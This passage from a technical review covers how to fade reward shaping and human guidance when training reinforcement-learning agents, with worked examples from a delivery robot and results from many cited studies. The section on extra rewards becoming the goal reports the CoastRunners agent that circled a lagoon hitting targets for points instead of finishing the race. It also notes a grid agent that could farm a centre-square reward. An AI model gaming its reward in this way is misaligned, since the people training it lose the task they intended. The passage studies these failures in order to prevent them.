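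Bahrpeyma adds a restriction that matters for automatic schedules. The theorem applies directly if the potential depends only on time. If the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or current policy, the result holds only for an enlarged problem that includes those quantities, which does not guarantee that the best policy for the original task is unchanged.

### Looking further ahead as guidance recedes

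A designer can also change how far ahead the agent plans. In Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, the guidance is a heuristic h(s), a guess at the best return achievable from each state. The method, HuRL, trains the agent on a modified reward and a smaller discount factor:

$$\tilde r=r+(1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,h(s'),\qquad \tilde\gamma=\lambda\gamma$$

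With λ = 0, the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. With λ = 1, the heuristic has no effect and the agent solves the original task. If the task's discount factor is 0.99, setting λ to 0.95 shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 17. Cheng and colleagues raise λ during training, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the designer chooses the starting value of λ and how fast it rises.

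They argue for the shorter horizon on the grounds that potentials alone still leave the learning algorithm with a difficult search. Even with perfect potentials, the algorithm still estimates the distant consequences of each action. With a shorter horizon, it can learn from nearby rewards and use the heuristic to account for long-term consequences.

A bad heuristic can still mislead the agent. Suppose the delivery robot's heuristic is the return its operator would achieve from each point. The operator would turn back at both intermediate points on the new route, so the heuristic is 0 at both, although the best returns from them are 9 and 10. On the familiar route, the heuristic is correct. The formula gives the familiar route a modified return of 6.48 for every λ and the new route a modified return of 8.10λ². The new route therefore becomes the best policy only once λ exceeds 0.894. If λ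 rises linearly from 0 to 1 over 100 episodes, this happens at episode 90.

Cheng and colleagues give a bound on the loss for an agent that solves the modified problem perfectly. If h is within ε of the best achievable return in every state, after adding the same constant everywhere if necessary, then

$$V^*-V^{\text{agent}}\le\left(\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{2}\varepsilon$$

Adding a constant makes no difference because the agent only compares states with each other. For the robot, ε is 5. With λ at 0.8, the bound is 39, far more than the 8.10 the robot could lose at most. With λ at 1, the heuristic has no effect, but the bound is still 5.

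Their second bound is more useful. It applies when the heuristic is the return of some real policy, as it is here, and depends only on how much the heuristic underestimates the states that the best policy visits. With λ at 0.8, it limits the robot's loss to

$$0.2\times0.9\times(9+0.72\times10)=2.92$$

The actual loss is 1.62. This bound does fall to zero as λ approaches 1, and with it the designer can focus on checking whether the teacher undervalues the states that an excellent agent would pass through.

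In simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs for each method, HuRL generally learned faster than soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control. The difference was largest in a reaching task with very little task reward. HuRL helped little with a running robot and may have settled on worse behaviour with a swimming robot. Adding potential-based shaping to soft actor-critic made it perform worse, which Cheng and colleagues attribute partly to the changed scale of the rewards.

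The results for the fade itself are less encouraging. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule kept λ almost constant at 0.95, and constant values above 0.98 did worse. Most of the gain there came from keeping the horizon short throughout training. When training is too limited for an agent to solve the original problem, it may do better on a slightly inaccurate version that it can solve, although this advantage would probably shrink with more training.

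### Letting results set the weight

Instead of fixing a schedule in advance, a designer can lower the weight as the agent gets better at the task. A simple rule is

$$w=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\bar G}{G_{\text{target}}}\Big)$$

where Ḡ is the average task return over recent runs and the designer chooses the target. This rule can get stuck. If the target is 8.10 and the delivery robot has mastered the familiar route, the weight is 1 − 6.48/8.10 = 0.2. With a bonus of 1 per agreed move, the new route is already the best policy at that weight. With a bonus of 5, the familiar route is still ahead, at 9.19 to 8.10, so the robot has no reason to switch, its task return stays the same and the weight never falls. Adding a deadline, after which the weight goes to zero regardless, would prevent this.

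Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let a program learn a separate weight for every state and action:

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+z(s,a)\,F(s,a)$$

Training alternates between improving the agent's policy on R′ and adjusting the weights z so that the resulting policy earns more task reward. Adjusting the weights is hard because the program has to estimate how the policy would have changed if the weights had been different. Hu and colleagues offer three approximations. The program can feed the weights into the policy as an input, track how the weights influenced the latest policy update, or carry that influence forward through all the updates so far. The last is the most thorough but needs the most computation.

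The weights can be negative, so the program can reverse bad advice as well as ignore it. Hu and colleagues report both outcomes in their tests, which include balancing a pole on a cart and controlling simulated robots. In the pole task, the task reward is -1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise, and the shaping term adds 0.1 when the agent pushes the cart towards the side where the pole is leaning.

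*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) applies the same two-level idea in a method called BARFI. The method learns weights for the task reward and the designer's extra reward, and it also learns a third term. It lets the agent's policy settle, then calculates how a small change in the weights would change the settled policy. BARFI also learns the discount factor and favours small values, which encourages rewards that give the agent useful feedback quickly.

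The table shows average scores on two tasks. In the pole task, the agent got extra reward for agreeing with either a good policy or a very bad one. In Mountain Car, it got extra reward for either agreeing with a good policy or moving fast. Scores close to 500 in the pole task and 1 in Mountain Car are nearly the best possible.

| Method | Pole, good advice | Pole, bad advice | Mountain Car, good advice | Mountain Car, speed |
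|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Extra reward simply added | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Extra reward used as a potential | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI did slightly worse than simple addition when the pole advice was good and far better when it was bad. The small loss is worth accepting for someone who doesn't know which kind of advice they have. BARFI also worked on a grid that gave a reward of 50 for entering the centre square and 100 for reaching the goal. An agent could get more reward by circling through the centre, but BARFI learned a negative weight for that square.

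Gupta and colleagues conclude that potential-based shaping often harms performance. The pole results look strange, because good advice failed and bad advice worked perfectly. The reason is that the advice depended on the action, and the agents trained directly on

$$\gamma F(s',a')-F(s,a)$$

With a bonus of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula can penalize agreement: an agent that follows the advice on every move loses 0.01 each time, while one that ignores the advice and then follows it gains 0.99. Potentials for actions leave the best policy unchanged only if the agent adds the potential back before choosing an action, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee does not hold in their test. Their scores show the risk of using the formula carelessly, but they are not evidence against potentials for states.

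Gupta and colleagues' theoretical objection to potential-based shaping is stronger. Policy-gradient algorithms use the agent's recent returns to adjust its policy directly. Gupta and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping does not change the average update of the basic version of these algorithms, though it can make individual updates noisier. A designer who uses such an algorithm should not expect potentials alone to speed up learning.

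*Reward Training Wheels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers the hardest tasks in this group. A second learning program, the teacher, sets a weight between 0 and 1 for each of several extra rewards given to the student, the agent being trained. Its inputs are the recent weights, task rewards and extra rewards, and its own reward is the student's task reward. The extra rewards come from engineers rather than from live feedback, but the same approach could weight a feedback model. The table shows success rates (%) in simulation for a robot moving through narrow corridors and a vehicle crossing steep, rough ground.

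| How the weights are set | Corridors | Rough ground |
|---|---|---|
| By the teacher | 82.67 | 76.67 |
| Fixed by an expert | 80.32 | 34.44 |
| At random | 76.15 | 12.22 |
| No learning, conventional planner | 71.01 | 53.33 |

The teacher's lead over the expert is small in the corridors and large on rough ground, where the expert's weights did worse than no reinforcement learning. Changing the weights at random did worst among the learning methods, so variation alone does not help. But the comparison includes only one set of fixed weights for each task, so the teacher may have done better because it found better weights, not because it changed them at the right times. Training a new student with the teacher's average weights held constant would separate the two explanations.

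A teacher that optimises only the task reward may also neglect extra rewards that people want to keep. On rough ground, one of the extra terms penalised the vehicle for tilting too far. In simulation, the teacher's students tilted slightly more than the expert's, by 0.05 degrees sideways and 0.73 degrees front to back. In tests on a physical vehicle they tilted less, by up to 47 per cent, so the extra tilt in simulation did no harm here. A designer should still keep safety requirements out of the teacher's control.

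Finally, a designer can let the agent pursue the guidance only as long as its task return does not suffer. The agent maximises the shaped return, subject to the condition that its task return G is at least as high as that of a reference policy, G_ref. A standard way to enforce such a condition is to add a multiplier α that grows whenever the agent falls short:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\alpha+\eta\,(G_{\text{ref}}-G)\big),\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

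The setting η controls how fast the weight reacts. Suppose the reference is a second robot, trained on task reward alone, that has found the new route and earns 8.10. While the guided robot takes the familiar route, it earns 1.62 less per episode. With η at 0.1 and a bonus of 1, the weight drops below 0.598 after five episodes. If the second robot has found only the familiar route, both earn 6.48, the condition holds and the weight stays at 1. The protection therefore depends on how good the reference policy is, and the designer has to train that policy too.

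## Training a deep network on a reward that changes

A fade schedule reduces the weight on guidance during training, but guidance can keep influencing a deep reinforcement-learning agent long after the schedule has reduced that weight. The agent still trains on rewards stored from earlier steps and on value estimates it formed when the weight was higher.

### Old rewards in the replay buffer

Suppose a replay buffer holds the last 100,000 steps, and the guidance weight starts at 1 and halves every 50,000 steps. If the program stores the finished sum R + wF at each step, the oldest reward in a full buffer carries four times the current weight. With u as the age of a step, the average stored weight, as a multiple of the current one, is

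$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\int_0^{100{,}000}2^{\,u/50{,}000}\,du=\frac{3}{2\ln 2}\approx 2.16$$

An agent that samples evenly from this buffer trains on the weight that the schedule set about 56,000 steps earlier.

| Step | Scheduled weight | Average weight in the buffer | Weight on the oldest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 150,000 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
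| 200,000 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

With a bonus of 1 per agreed move, the delivery robot's new route becomes the best policy once the weight drops below 0.598. The schedule reaches that point at around step 37,000, but the average weight in the buffer doesn't reach it until about step 82,000. The buffer also lags behind a schedule that ends at exactly zero. If the weight falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 100,000 steps, the average in the buffer is still 0.5 when the schedule ends, and the last of the guidance leaves the buffer at step 200,000.

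The remedy is to store R and F separately and combine them using the current weight each time the algorithm samples a step. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026) use this approach with a rising weight, so that agents first learn a task and then face increasing penalties for undesirable behaviour such as jerky movement. They report that reusing the early experience in this way is critical for stable training. On four robot-arm tasks, the two-stage method succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.1 per cent for agents trained on the full reward from the start. That comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much reusing the early experience contributed.

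If the feedback model is still learning, F itself goes out of date. *PEBBLE* (2021), a method for learning rewards from human preferences, recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. This made training more stable and improved performance considerably. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by using on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's experience. These algorithms need more experience and therefore, in this setting, more human feedback.

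The program should store each takeover and its timing instead of the computed penalty, so that the designer can change the size of the penalty later. Prioritised replay, which PHIL uses, also needs its priorities recalculated when the reward changes, because a step's priority depends on its prediction error, which depends on its reward.

### Keeping potentials matched

If the program updates only one of the two potentials in a stored shaping reward, the potentials no longer cancel over a run.

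The delivery robot's potentials along the familiar route are 0, 4, 6 and 0. Suppose the feedback model has since doubled them, and the program uses the new value for each arrival but the old value for each departure. The three shaping rewards become

$$0.9\times8-0=7.2,\qquad 0.9\times12-4=6.8,\qquad 0-6=-6$$

After discounting, these add up to 8.46 instead of 0. The familiar route's return rises from 6.48 to 14.94, which is more than the new route's 8.10.

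Bahrpeyma distinguishes this mistake from two legitimate choices. The program can store both potentials as they were when the agent made the move, which preserves the cancellation along the original run. Or it can recompute both from the current model, so that every stored step has an ordinary fixed-potential reward and the original theorem applies until the next update. Neither choice gives the critic a stable target, because the first mixes rewards from many versions of the potential in each batch and the second changes all the rewards at every update. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which works better. Recomputing both seems the safer default, since it at least makes every batch consistent. Algorithms that add up rewards over several steps before updating need the same care, because one mismatched step makes the whole sum wrong.

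### Old bonuses in the critic

Correcting the stored rewards corrects the critic only gradually, because its estimates still include the bonuses it had predicted would follow each action.

Most deep agents slow this down further with a target network, an older copy of the critic that supplies the value of the next state. Without one, every update to the critic would also change the target of the next update, and training could become unstable. With one, a change in reward reaches states only one move further back each time the program refreshes the copy.

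Suppose an agent has been earning a bonus of 1 at every step, and the designer cuts its weight to 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's estimates still contain 100 points of expected bonuses. Even if the critic fits its targets perfectly between refreshes of the target network (the copy of the critic used to compute those targets), 100 × 0.99ⁿ points remain after n refreshes. Removing half the points therefore takes 69 refreshes, or 69,000 steps if the program refreshes the copy every 1,000 steps. Many systems instead move the copy a small fraction of the way towards the critic at every update. With a fraction of 0.005, removing half the points takes about 14,000 updates.

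A designer can avoid most of this lag by training one critic on the task reward and another on the guidance:

$$Q(s,a)=Q_R(s,a)+w\,Q_F(s,a)$$

Neither estimate now includes the weight. For the delivery robot with a bonus of 1, the task critic estimates 6.48 for the familiar route and 8.10 for the new one, while the guidance critic estimates 2.71 and 0. With a weight of 1, the familiar route has the higher total, 9.19 to 8.10. Lowering the weight to 0.5 reduces the familiar route's total to 7.84, so the new route ranks higher without any retraining.

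Both critics must use the same next action, the one the agent would take. If each used the action with its own highest estimate, their sum at the depot would be 8.10 + 2.71 = 10.81, which no route earns. The estimates also depend on the agent's policy, so both critics need some retraining when that policy changes.

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) modified soft actor-critic so that the critic has a separate output for each part of the reward. The simple version performed clearly worse than the original algorithm. Soft actor-critic keeps two critics and uses the lower estimate, because critics tend to overestimate. Taking the lower estimate separately for each part of the reward made the total too low, so they took all the parts from whichever critic had the lower total. They also added a method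 for reconciling the conflicting updates that different parts of the reward produce. With both changes, the agent slightly outperformed the original on average across eight tasks, though its results varied more.

Separate outputs also let the designer measure how much guidance affects the agent's choices. MacGlashan and colleagues remove one part of the reward from the total and calculate how much the agent's preferred action would change. A large bonus can have almost no influence if the agent receives it regardless of which action it takes.

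A more drastic separation is to train two policies, one to explore and another to perform the task, as in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021). Its bonuses reward unfamiliar states and shrink as the agent explores, so the reward changes during training, as it does when human guidance fades. The two-policy version was less sensitive than a single policy to the size of the bonus and to how fast it shrank.

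### Normalising and clipping

Deep networks learn best when rewards are neither tiny nor huge, so many programs rescale them automatically. If a reward is meant to fade during training, this rescaling can cancel the fade without any error message.

Dividing an agreement bonus by its own standard deviation before applying the weight can cancel a scheduled fade. Suppose the agent at first agrees with the person half the time. The bonus is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.5 and each agreement adds 1/0.5 = 2 to the reward. Later the agent agrees 99 per cent of the time, the standard deviation falls to 0.0995, and each agreement would add 10.05 at full weight. If the schedule has meanwhile cut the weight from 1 to 0.2, each agreement still adds 0.2 × 10.05 = 2.01. Applying the weight before normalising is worse, because the division then removes the weight completely.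 The designer should measure the scale of F early in training, keep that value fixed, and apply the weight after dividing by it.

Normalising the sum of the two rewards can make the bonus shrink faster than its weight. Before the robot has made any deliveries, only the bonus varies, and each agreement again adds 2 after normalisation. Once the robot regularly completes the familiar route with a weight of 0.5, its rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. Their standard deviation is 3.77, so normalisation shrinks a bonus of 0.5 to 0.13. The bonus is now 15 times smaller, although the weight has only halved. Its size relative to the task reward is still correct, so the best policy does not change. But the bonus now has much less influence relative to anything the program does not rescale, such as a cloning loss.

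Clipping is a cruder method, often used in programs for Atari games, that replaces every reward with its sign (−1, 0 or 1). If the program clips the sum of the task reward and the bonus, a bonus of 0.001 counts as much as a bonus of 1. The robot's familiar route then earns 1 on every move, for a return of 2.71, while the new route earns 1 at delivery, for a return of 0.81. These returns are the same for any positive bonus weight, so fading the bonus has no effect until its weight reaches zero. Clipping only the task reward would fix this, but the deliveries worth 8 and 10 would both become 1.

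Language-model training often uses GRPO, an algorithm that scores several responses to the same prompt and normalises the scores within the group. Suppose two responses both fail the task, and the guidance term gives them 0 and 1. Their normalised scores are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the guidance weight is 1 or 0.01. Gradually lowering the weight therefore doesn't weaken the guidance on prompts where every response fails.

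*GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, which is meant to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. When one response earns neither of two rewards and another earns one or both, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 in either case, whereas GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. The designer has to apply any changing weight after normalising, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) does with a reward whose influence grows during training.

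### Shifting a potential by a constant

Adding the same number to every potential except the terminal ones leaves the best policy unchanged. It can still decide whether a deep network learns the task, as Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found. They write the shift as

$$\Phi_b(s)=\Phi(s)+\frac{b}{\gamma-1}$$

which adds b to the reward for every ordinary move. With b = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, every potential falls by 100. Each ordinary move then earns 1 more, and the move that ends the run earns 100 more. After discounting, these extras add up to 100 whenever the run ends, so they cannot favour one policy over another.

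Adding a constant b to every reward affects learning because the agent compares each reward with what it already expects. If all its estimates start at Q₀, an action looks better after the first try only if its reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the task's usual reward per step. Moves towards a higher potential then tend to look good at once, and other moves look bad. On a grid with a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward only at the goal, agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when b matched their starting estimates. For estimates that started at 1, the right b was 0.05.

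They then trained deep Q-networks, which estimate action values with a neural network, ten times for each value of b. In Mountain Car, where every step carries a penalty of 1, the potential rewarded speed. The agents solved the task reliably only with b at 0 or 1, and did best at 1, which cancels the penalty. In Cart Pole, where every step gives a reward of 1, the potential rewarded keeping the pole upright. Agents with b at 0 or below learned faster than agents without shaping, but those with b above 0 hardly learned at all, probably because a positive b adds a large reward to the final move, which in Cart Pole is usually the one where the pole falls.

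A shift also complicates fading. If the shift adds −100 to every potential and the weight on the potential drops from 1 to 0.9, the correct value of every action falls by 10, and the critic has to relearn all the values. It is better to fade only the original potential and keep the shift constant.

### Learning the potential from a vision-language model

Few people can write a potential for camera images. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, get one from a small vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. Every 4,000 steps, the program shows the model 20 pairs of images from the agent's experience and asks which image in each pair is closer to a goal such as "Open a drawer". A second network learns from the answers to score each image. The program maps these scores to potentials between 0 and 0.9,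 so that none exceeds the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and then recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.

In all seven simulated robot-arm tasks, agents with this potential learned faster than agents with only the task reward. Adding the same kind of learned score directly to the reward worked about as well in two of the five main comparisons, but interfered with learning in the other three. The potential helped even though the labels were poor, with accuracy ranging from 48 to 75 per cent. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5 per cent. In four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time, whichever order the images came in.

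A further test replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Agents learned faster when at least 60 per cent of the labels were correct. When most labels were wrong, they started more slowly than unshaped agents but still learned the task and eventually did better, even when every label was wrong. Misleading labels cannot have taught them where the goal was. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping made the agents explore more. Part of the gap may also be due to the replay buffers, which held up to 200,000 steps for the shaped agents and 1,000,000 for the unshaped ones.

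Müller and Kudenko cite the theorem on changing potentials to argue that shaping does not change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma objects that their description leaves unclear whether the program recomputes both potentials in each stored step. If it does, as seems likely, the guarantee comes from the theorem for fixed potentials, applied again after each update. Müller and Kudenko also warn that the frequent changes may hinder convergence.

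### Using the agent's own estimates as the potential

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, need no outside source. Their potential is the agent's current estimate of the best return from each state, multiplied by a constant η:

$$\Phi(s)=\eta\,\max_a Q(s,a)$$

For agents that use a table, they proved that learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. The potential then settles at η/(1 + η) times the true best return. (The theorem as printed leaves out the η on top, but the proof includes it.)

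In tests on 40 Atari games, the best value of η was about 2, roughly 400 times the proven limit. The median score rose from 45 to 60 per cent of human level. Performance improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and got worse in six. Those counts probably overstate the benefit, because Adamczyk and colleagues picked the best of six values of η for each game after seeing the results of only five runs per value.

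The gain may also simply reflect a higher learning rate. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for a basic algorithm that learns state values, their method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. With η at 2, the learning rate triples and the rewards shrink to a third of their size. The equivalence is only partial for the algorithm used in the Atari tests, but a fair comparison would still have tuned the unshaped agent's learning rate.

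This potential contains no human knowledge and draws the agent towards states it already values. A designer who combines it with human guidance should compute it from a critic trained on the task reward alone. Otherwise, the old bonuses in the critic become part of the potential and keep steering the agent after the guidance has faded.

### What to log

Bahrpeyma recommends measuring task return throughout training and reporting the shaped return separately. A designer who fades human guidance needs five numbers at every evaluation:

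| Quantity | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Task return | Discounted sum of R, with exploration switched off and no operator | It falls after the weight changes and does not recover |
| Shaping return | Discounted sum of F over the same runs, before applying the weight | It rises while task return stays flat |
| Guidance weight | The scheduled weight, and the average in the buffer if the program stores summed rewards | The two numbers differ |
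| Agreement rate | Share of a fixed set of states where the agent chooses the action the person prefers | It stays high after the fade while task return is below target |
| Takeover rate | Takeovers per 1,000 steps in separate supervised runs | It rises as the weight falls |

The shaping return should exclude the weight, so that a scheduled change in the weight is not mistaken for a change in behaviour. A robot that keeps to the familiar route with a bonus of 1 has a shaping return of 2.71 throughout training. If the weight were included, the return would fall to 0.27 when the weight reached 0.1, although the robot's driving had not changed.

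The shaping return of a potential-based term can also be used to test the code. In every completed run, it should equal −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. If it doesn't, the program has a non-zero terminal potential, mismatched versions or some other mistake.

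## Testing whether guidance has locked the agent in

The delivery robot can finish training on the familiar route for four different reasons, and fading the guidance removes only two of them.

| Cause of lock-in | In the delivery robot | Can fading cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The extra reward changes the best policy | The bonus makes the familiar route worth more than the new one | Yes, if the agent goes on learning once the weight is low enough |
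| The agent never collects data on the better behaviour | The robot never completes the new route | No, the agent has to explore |
| The network holds on to what it learned early | The robot completes the new route, but its estimates hardly move | No, the designer may have to reset part of the network |
| The agent copies a teacher it could surpass | A cloning loss keeps pulling the robot towards the operator's choices | Yes, if the designer fades the copying as well as the bonus |

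All four produce the same symptom, a task return that stops rising too early, and several can be present at once.

### Extra rewards that become the goal

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of an agent pursuing the wrong reward. The agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. But the agent had no other reward, so fading the points would have left it with nothing to learn from.

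*Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared agents that had a task reward separate from the shaped reward. The agents played a simplified strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds units and attacks an enemy. In the hardest of three tasks, the task reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward gave 5 for a win but 7 for every combat unit, plus smaller amounts for other useful steps, so one unit was worth more than winning the game. A typical agent trained on the shaped reward built workers, barracks and combat units but had not won by time step 6,000.

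Action guidance trains an auxiliary agent on the shaped reward and a main agent on only the task reward. At first the auxiliary agent chooses 95 per cent of the actions. In the long version, its share stays at that level for 2 million steps and then falls to zero over another 7 million. In the short version, these periods are 800,000 and 1 million steps. Some versions also skip updates from batches of experience that contain no reward. The table shows the average task reward over ten training runs.

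| Training | Reach and attack the enemy | Produce combat units | Win the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Action guidance, long | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Action guidance, long, with skipping | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |
| Action guidance, short | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Action guidance, short, with skipping | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |

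The shaped reward probably prevented some wins, but the jump from 0.08 to 0.52 is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Long guidance without skipping scored only 0.11, and the results behind the 0.52 had a wide reported spread of 0.35.

The task of producing combat units is more informative. Agents trained on the shaped reward harvested every resource before they built their first unit. In one example, such an agent had three units at time step 1,410, while an agent trained with action guidance had three at 890. The reported score does not reflect this delay because it counts units no matter how late they are produced. A discounted task return would have shown the difference.

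Main agents with the long version of guidance also harvested everything first. They never received the shaped reward, so they must have picked up the habit from the experience the auxiliary agent supplied, not from a change in the best policy. Main agents with the short version learned to harvest and build at the same time, but failed at the hardest task. Huang and Ontañón suggest that longer guidance helps an agent find the reward more reliably but leaves more bias in how it does the task.

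Bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states can have the same effect as a badly weighted human bonus. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested one on a grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With the two larger bonuses tested, the trained agents took 60.5 and 62.0 steps on average, compared with 51.8 and 51.2 for agents that had the bonus subtracted at the end of each run. The bonus therefore made the route about a fifth longer than necessary, but agents with no bonus hardly ever reached the goal within the limit of 640 steps. The differences are statistically significant across episodes, but the comparison seems to rest on one training run per setting, so it gives little indication of how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

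They also ran a cliff-walking task ten times, with agents that stored their values in a table. Agents with no bonus learned to reach the goal, but agents with an exploration bonus did not. A version with repayment also failed, even though repayment leaves the best policy unchanged. Repayment worked only when the researchers also subtracted the bonus's running average at each step.

Removing a bonus can also do damage. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* and lowered the weight on an exploration bonus linearly, reaching zero halfway through training. Over 20 runs, the agents did well at first, but their performance fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. The game's own reward was apparently too rare to sustain what they had learned. A designer who saw only the final scores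 might blame the guidance for harm caused by removing it.

The most successful method in that study kept the bonus and gradually phased in a correction to it. It beat a constant, uncorrected bonus by a margin that chance would produce about 4 per cent of the time. This suggests that the constant bonus was holding the agents back, but Forbes and colleagues report a significant lead over it for only one of the three versions of their method that they tested.

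### Running out of exploration

Even when the best policy is the right one again, the agent may no longer be able to find it. For example, if the delivery robot gets a bonus of 1 per agreed move and the bonus's weight falls by 1 per cent per episode, the new route becomes the best policy at episode 52. If the robot's exploration rate starts at 1 and falls by 5 per cent per episode, it is 0.95ᵏ after k episodes. Whenever the robot does not explore, it does what the operator would do.

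An exploring robot chooses evenly between two options, so it goes against the operator with a probability of half the exploration rate. To complete the new route it has to do this three times, once at the depot and once at each of the next two points. The probability of a full trip in an episode is therefore

$$P_k=\left(\frac{0.95^{k}}{2}\right)^{3}$$

Adding this up over all episodes gives the expected number of full trips:

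$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}P_k=\frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{1-0.95^{3}}\approx 0.88,\qquad \sum_{k=52}^{\infty}P_k\approx 0.0003$$

Nearly all the exploration happens while the bonus still favours the familiar route. From episode 52 onwards, the robot completes the new route on average only once in about 3,400 training runs. In about four out of ten runs, it never completes the new route. In the others, it usually does so only once or twice, and a single trip raises only the value of the last move.

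A slower fade of the bonus would make this worse, because the exploration rate would be even lower when the new route became the best policy. The robot needs to keep exploring after the guidance ends. If the exploration rate also fell by only 1 per cent per episode, the robot would make about 0.88 full trips after episode 52. The designer can also raise the rate after the guidance ends. At a constant rate of 0.5, the robot completes the new route once in 64 episodes on average, even if it still prefers the operator's choice, and has a 95 per cent chance of at least one full trip in 190 episodes.

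*A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) reports a similar training scheme for agents defending a computer network. The agent first learned only to match a teacher's recommendations, and the researchers then cut the weight on the teacher by 25 per cent per training interval. Over the same intervals they raised a term that rewards the agent for varied choices, and they lowered it only after the guidance had ended. The guided agents reached the teacher's level by about episode 20, five times as fast as unguided agents, which caught up by about episode 180. The guided agents showed no sign of lock-in, but the study did not test the same gradual reduction in guidance without the increased reward for variety, so it cannot show that this reward prevented lock-in.

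### Early training that sticks

A deep network may fail to learn from good data because of what it learned before. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They let the agent collect 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then trained it normally. It had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

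In a second experiment, training an agent with nine updates per step made it perform poorly. A new agent with fresh networks then started with everything in the first agent's replay buffer. On average over ten runs, the new agent improved quickly and approached the best performance on the task. The first agent had therefore collected adequate data but could not learn from it.

To remedy this, Nikishin and colleagues propose resetting some or all of the network's layers at intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Resetting raised the average of the middle half of the scores on a set of simulated control tasks, with ten runs per task, from 501 to 656 for agents that received exact measurements and from 569 to 762 for agents that learned from images. Emptying the buffer as well made the results much worse. Performance drops after each reset, but it recovered within a few thousand steps in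 a task where the original agent already did well. On a physical robot, an operator would have to supervise those steps closely.

None of these agents had a teacher, so the experiments do not show that human guidance causes this damage. But guided training often involves similar conditions, because people supply few examples and the algorithm reuses them many times. The broader term "loss of plasticity" refers to a network's declining ability to learn from new data, which would also make it harder for an agent to change its behavior after guidance ends. If the network is the problem, lowering the guidance weight further will not help.

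### Copying a weaker teacher

Guidance that rewards agreement can raise a beginner to its teacher's level and then keep it there. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, tested this with language models that do household chores, shop and carry out science experiments in simulated environments. They deliberately chose teachers smaller than the students. In one pairing, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, already trained on the tasks, guided one with 7 billion. For every token the student wrote, the guidance term was

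$$A=\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}-\log \pi_{\text{student}}$$

where each π is the probability that the model gives to that token. The term encourages the student to write tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does. The table shows average success on the main test set for each of the three environments, after 150 training updates.

| Guidance for the larger student | Average success (%) |
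|---|---|
| Constant | 45.0 |
| None | 54.1 |
| Full strength for 80 updates, then none | 57.2 |
| Straight-line fade over 80 updates | 63.5 |
| Straight-line fade over 40 updates | 59.6 |
| Straight-line fade over 20 updates | 68.3 |
| Weight tied to the student's progress | 69.7 |

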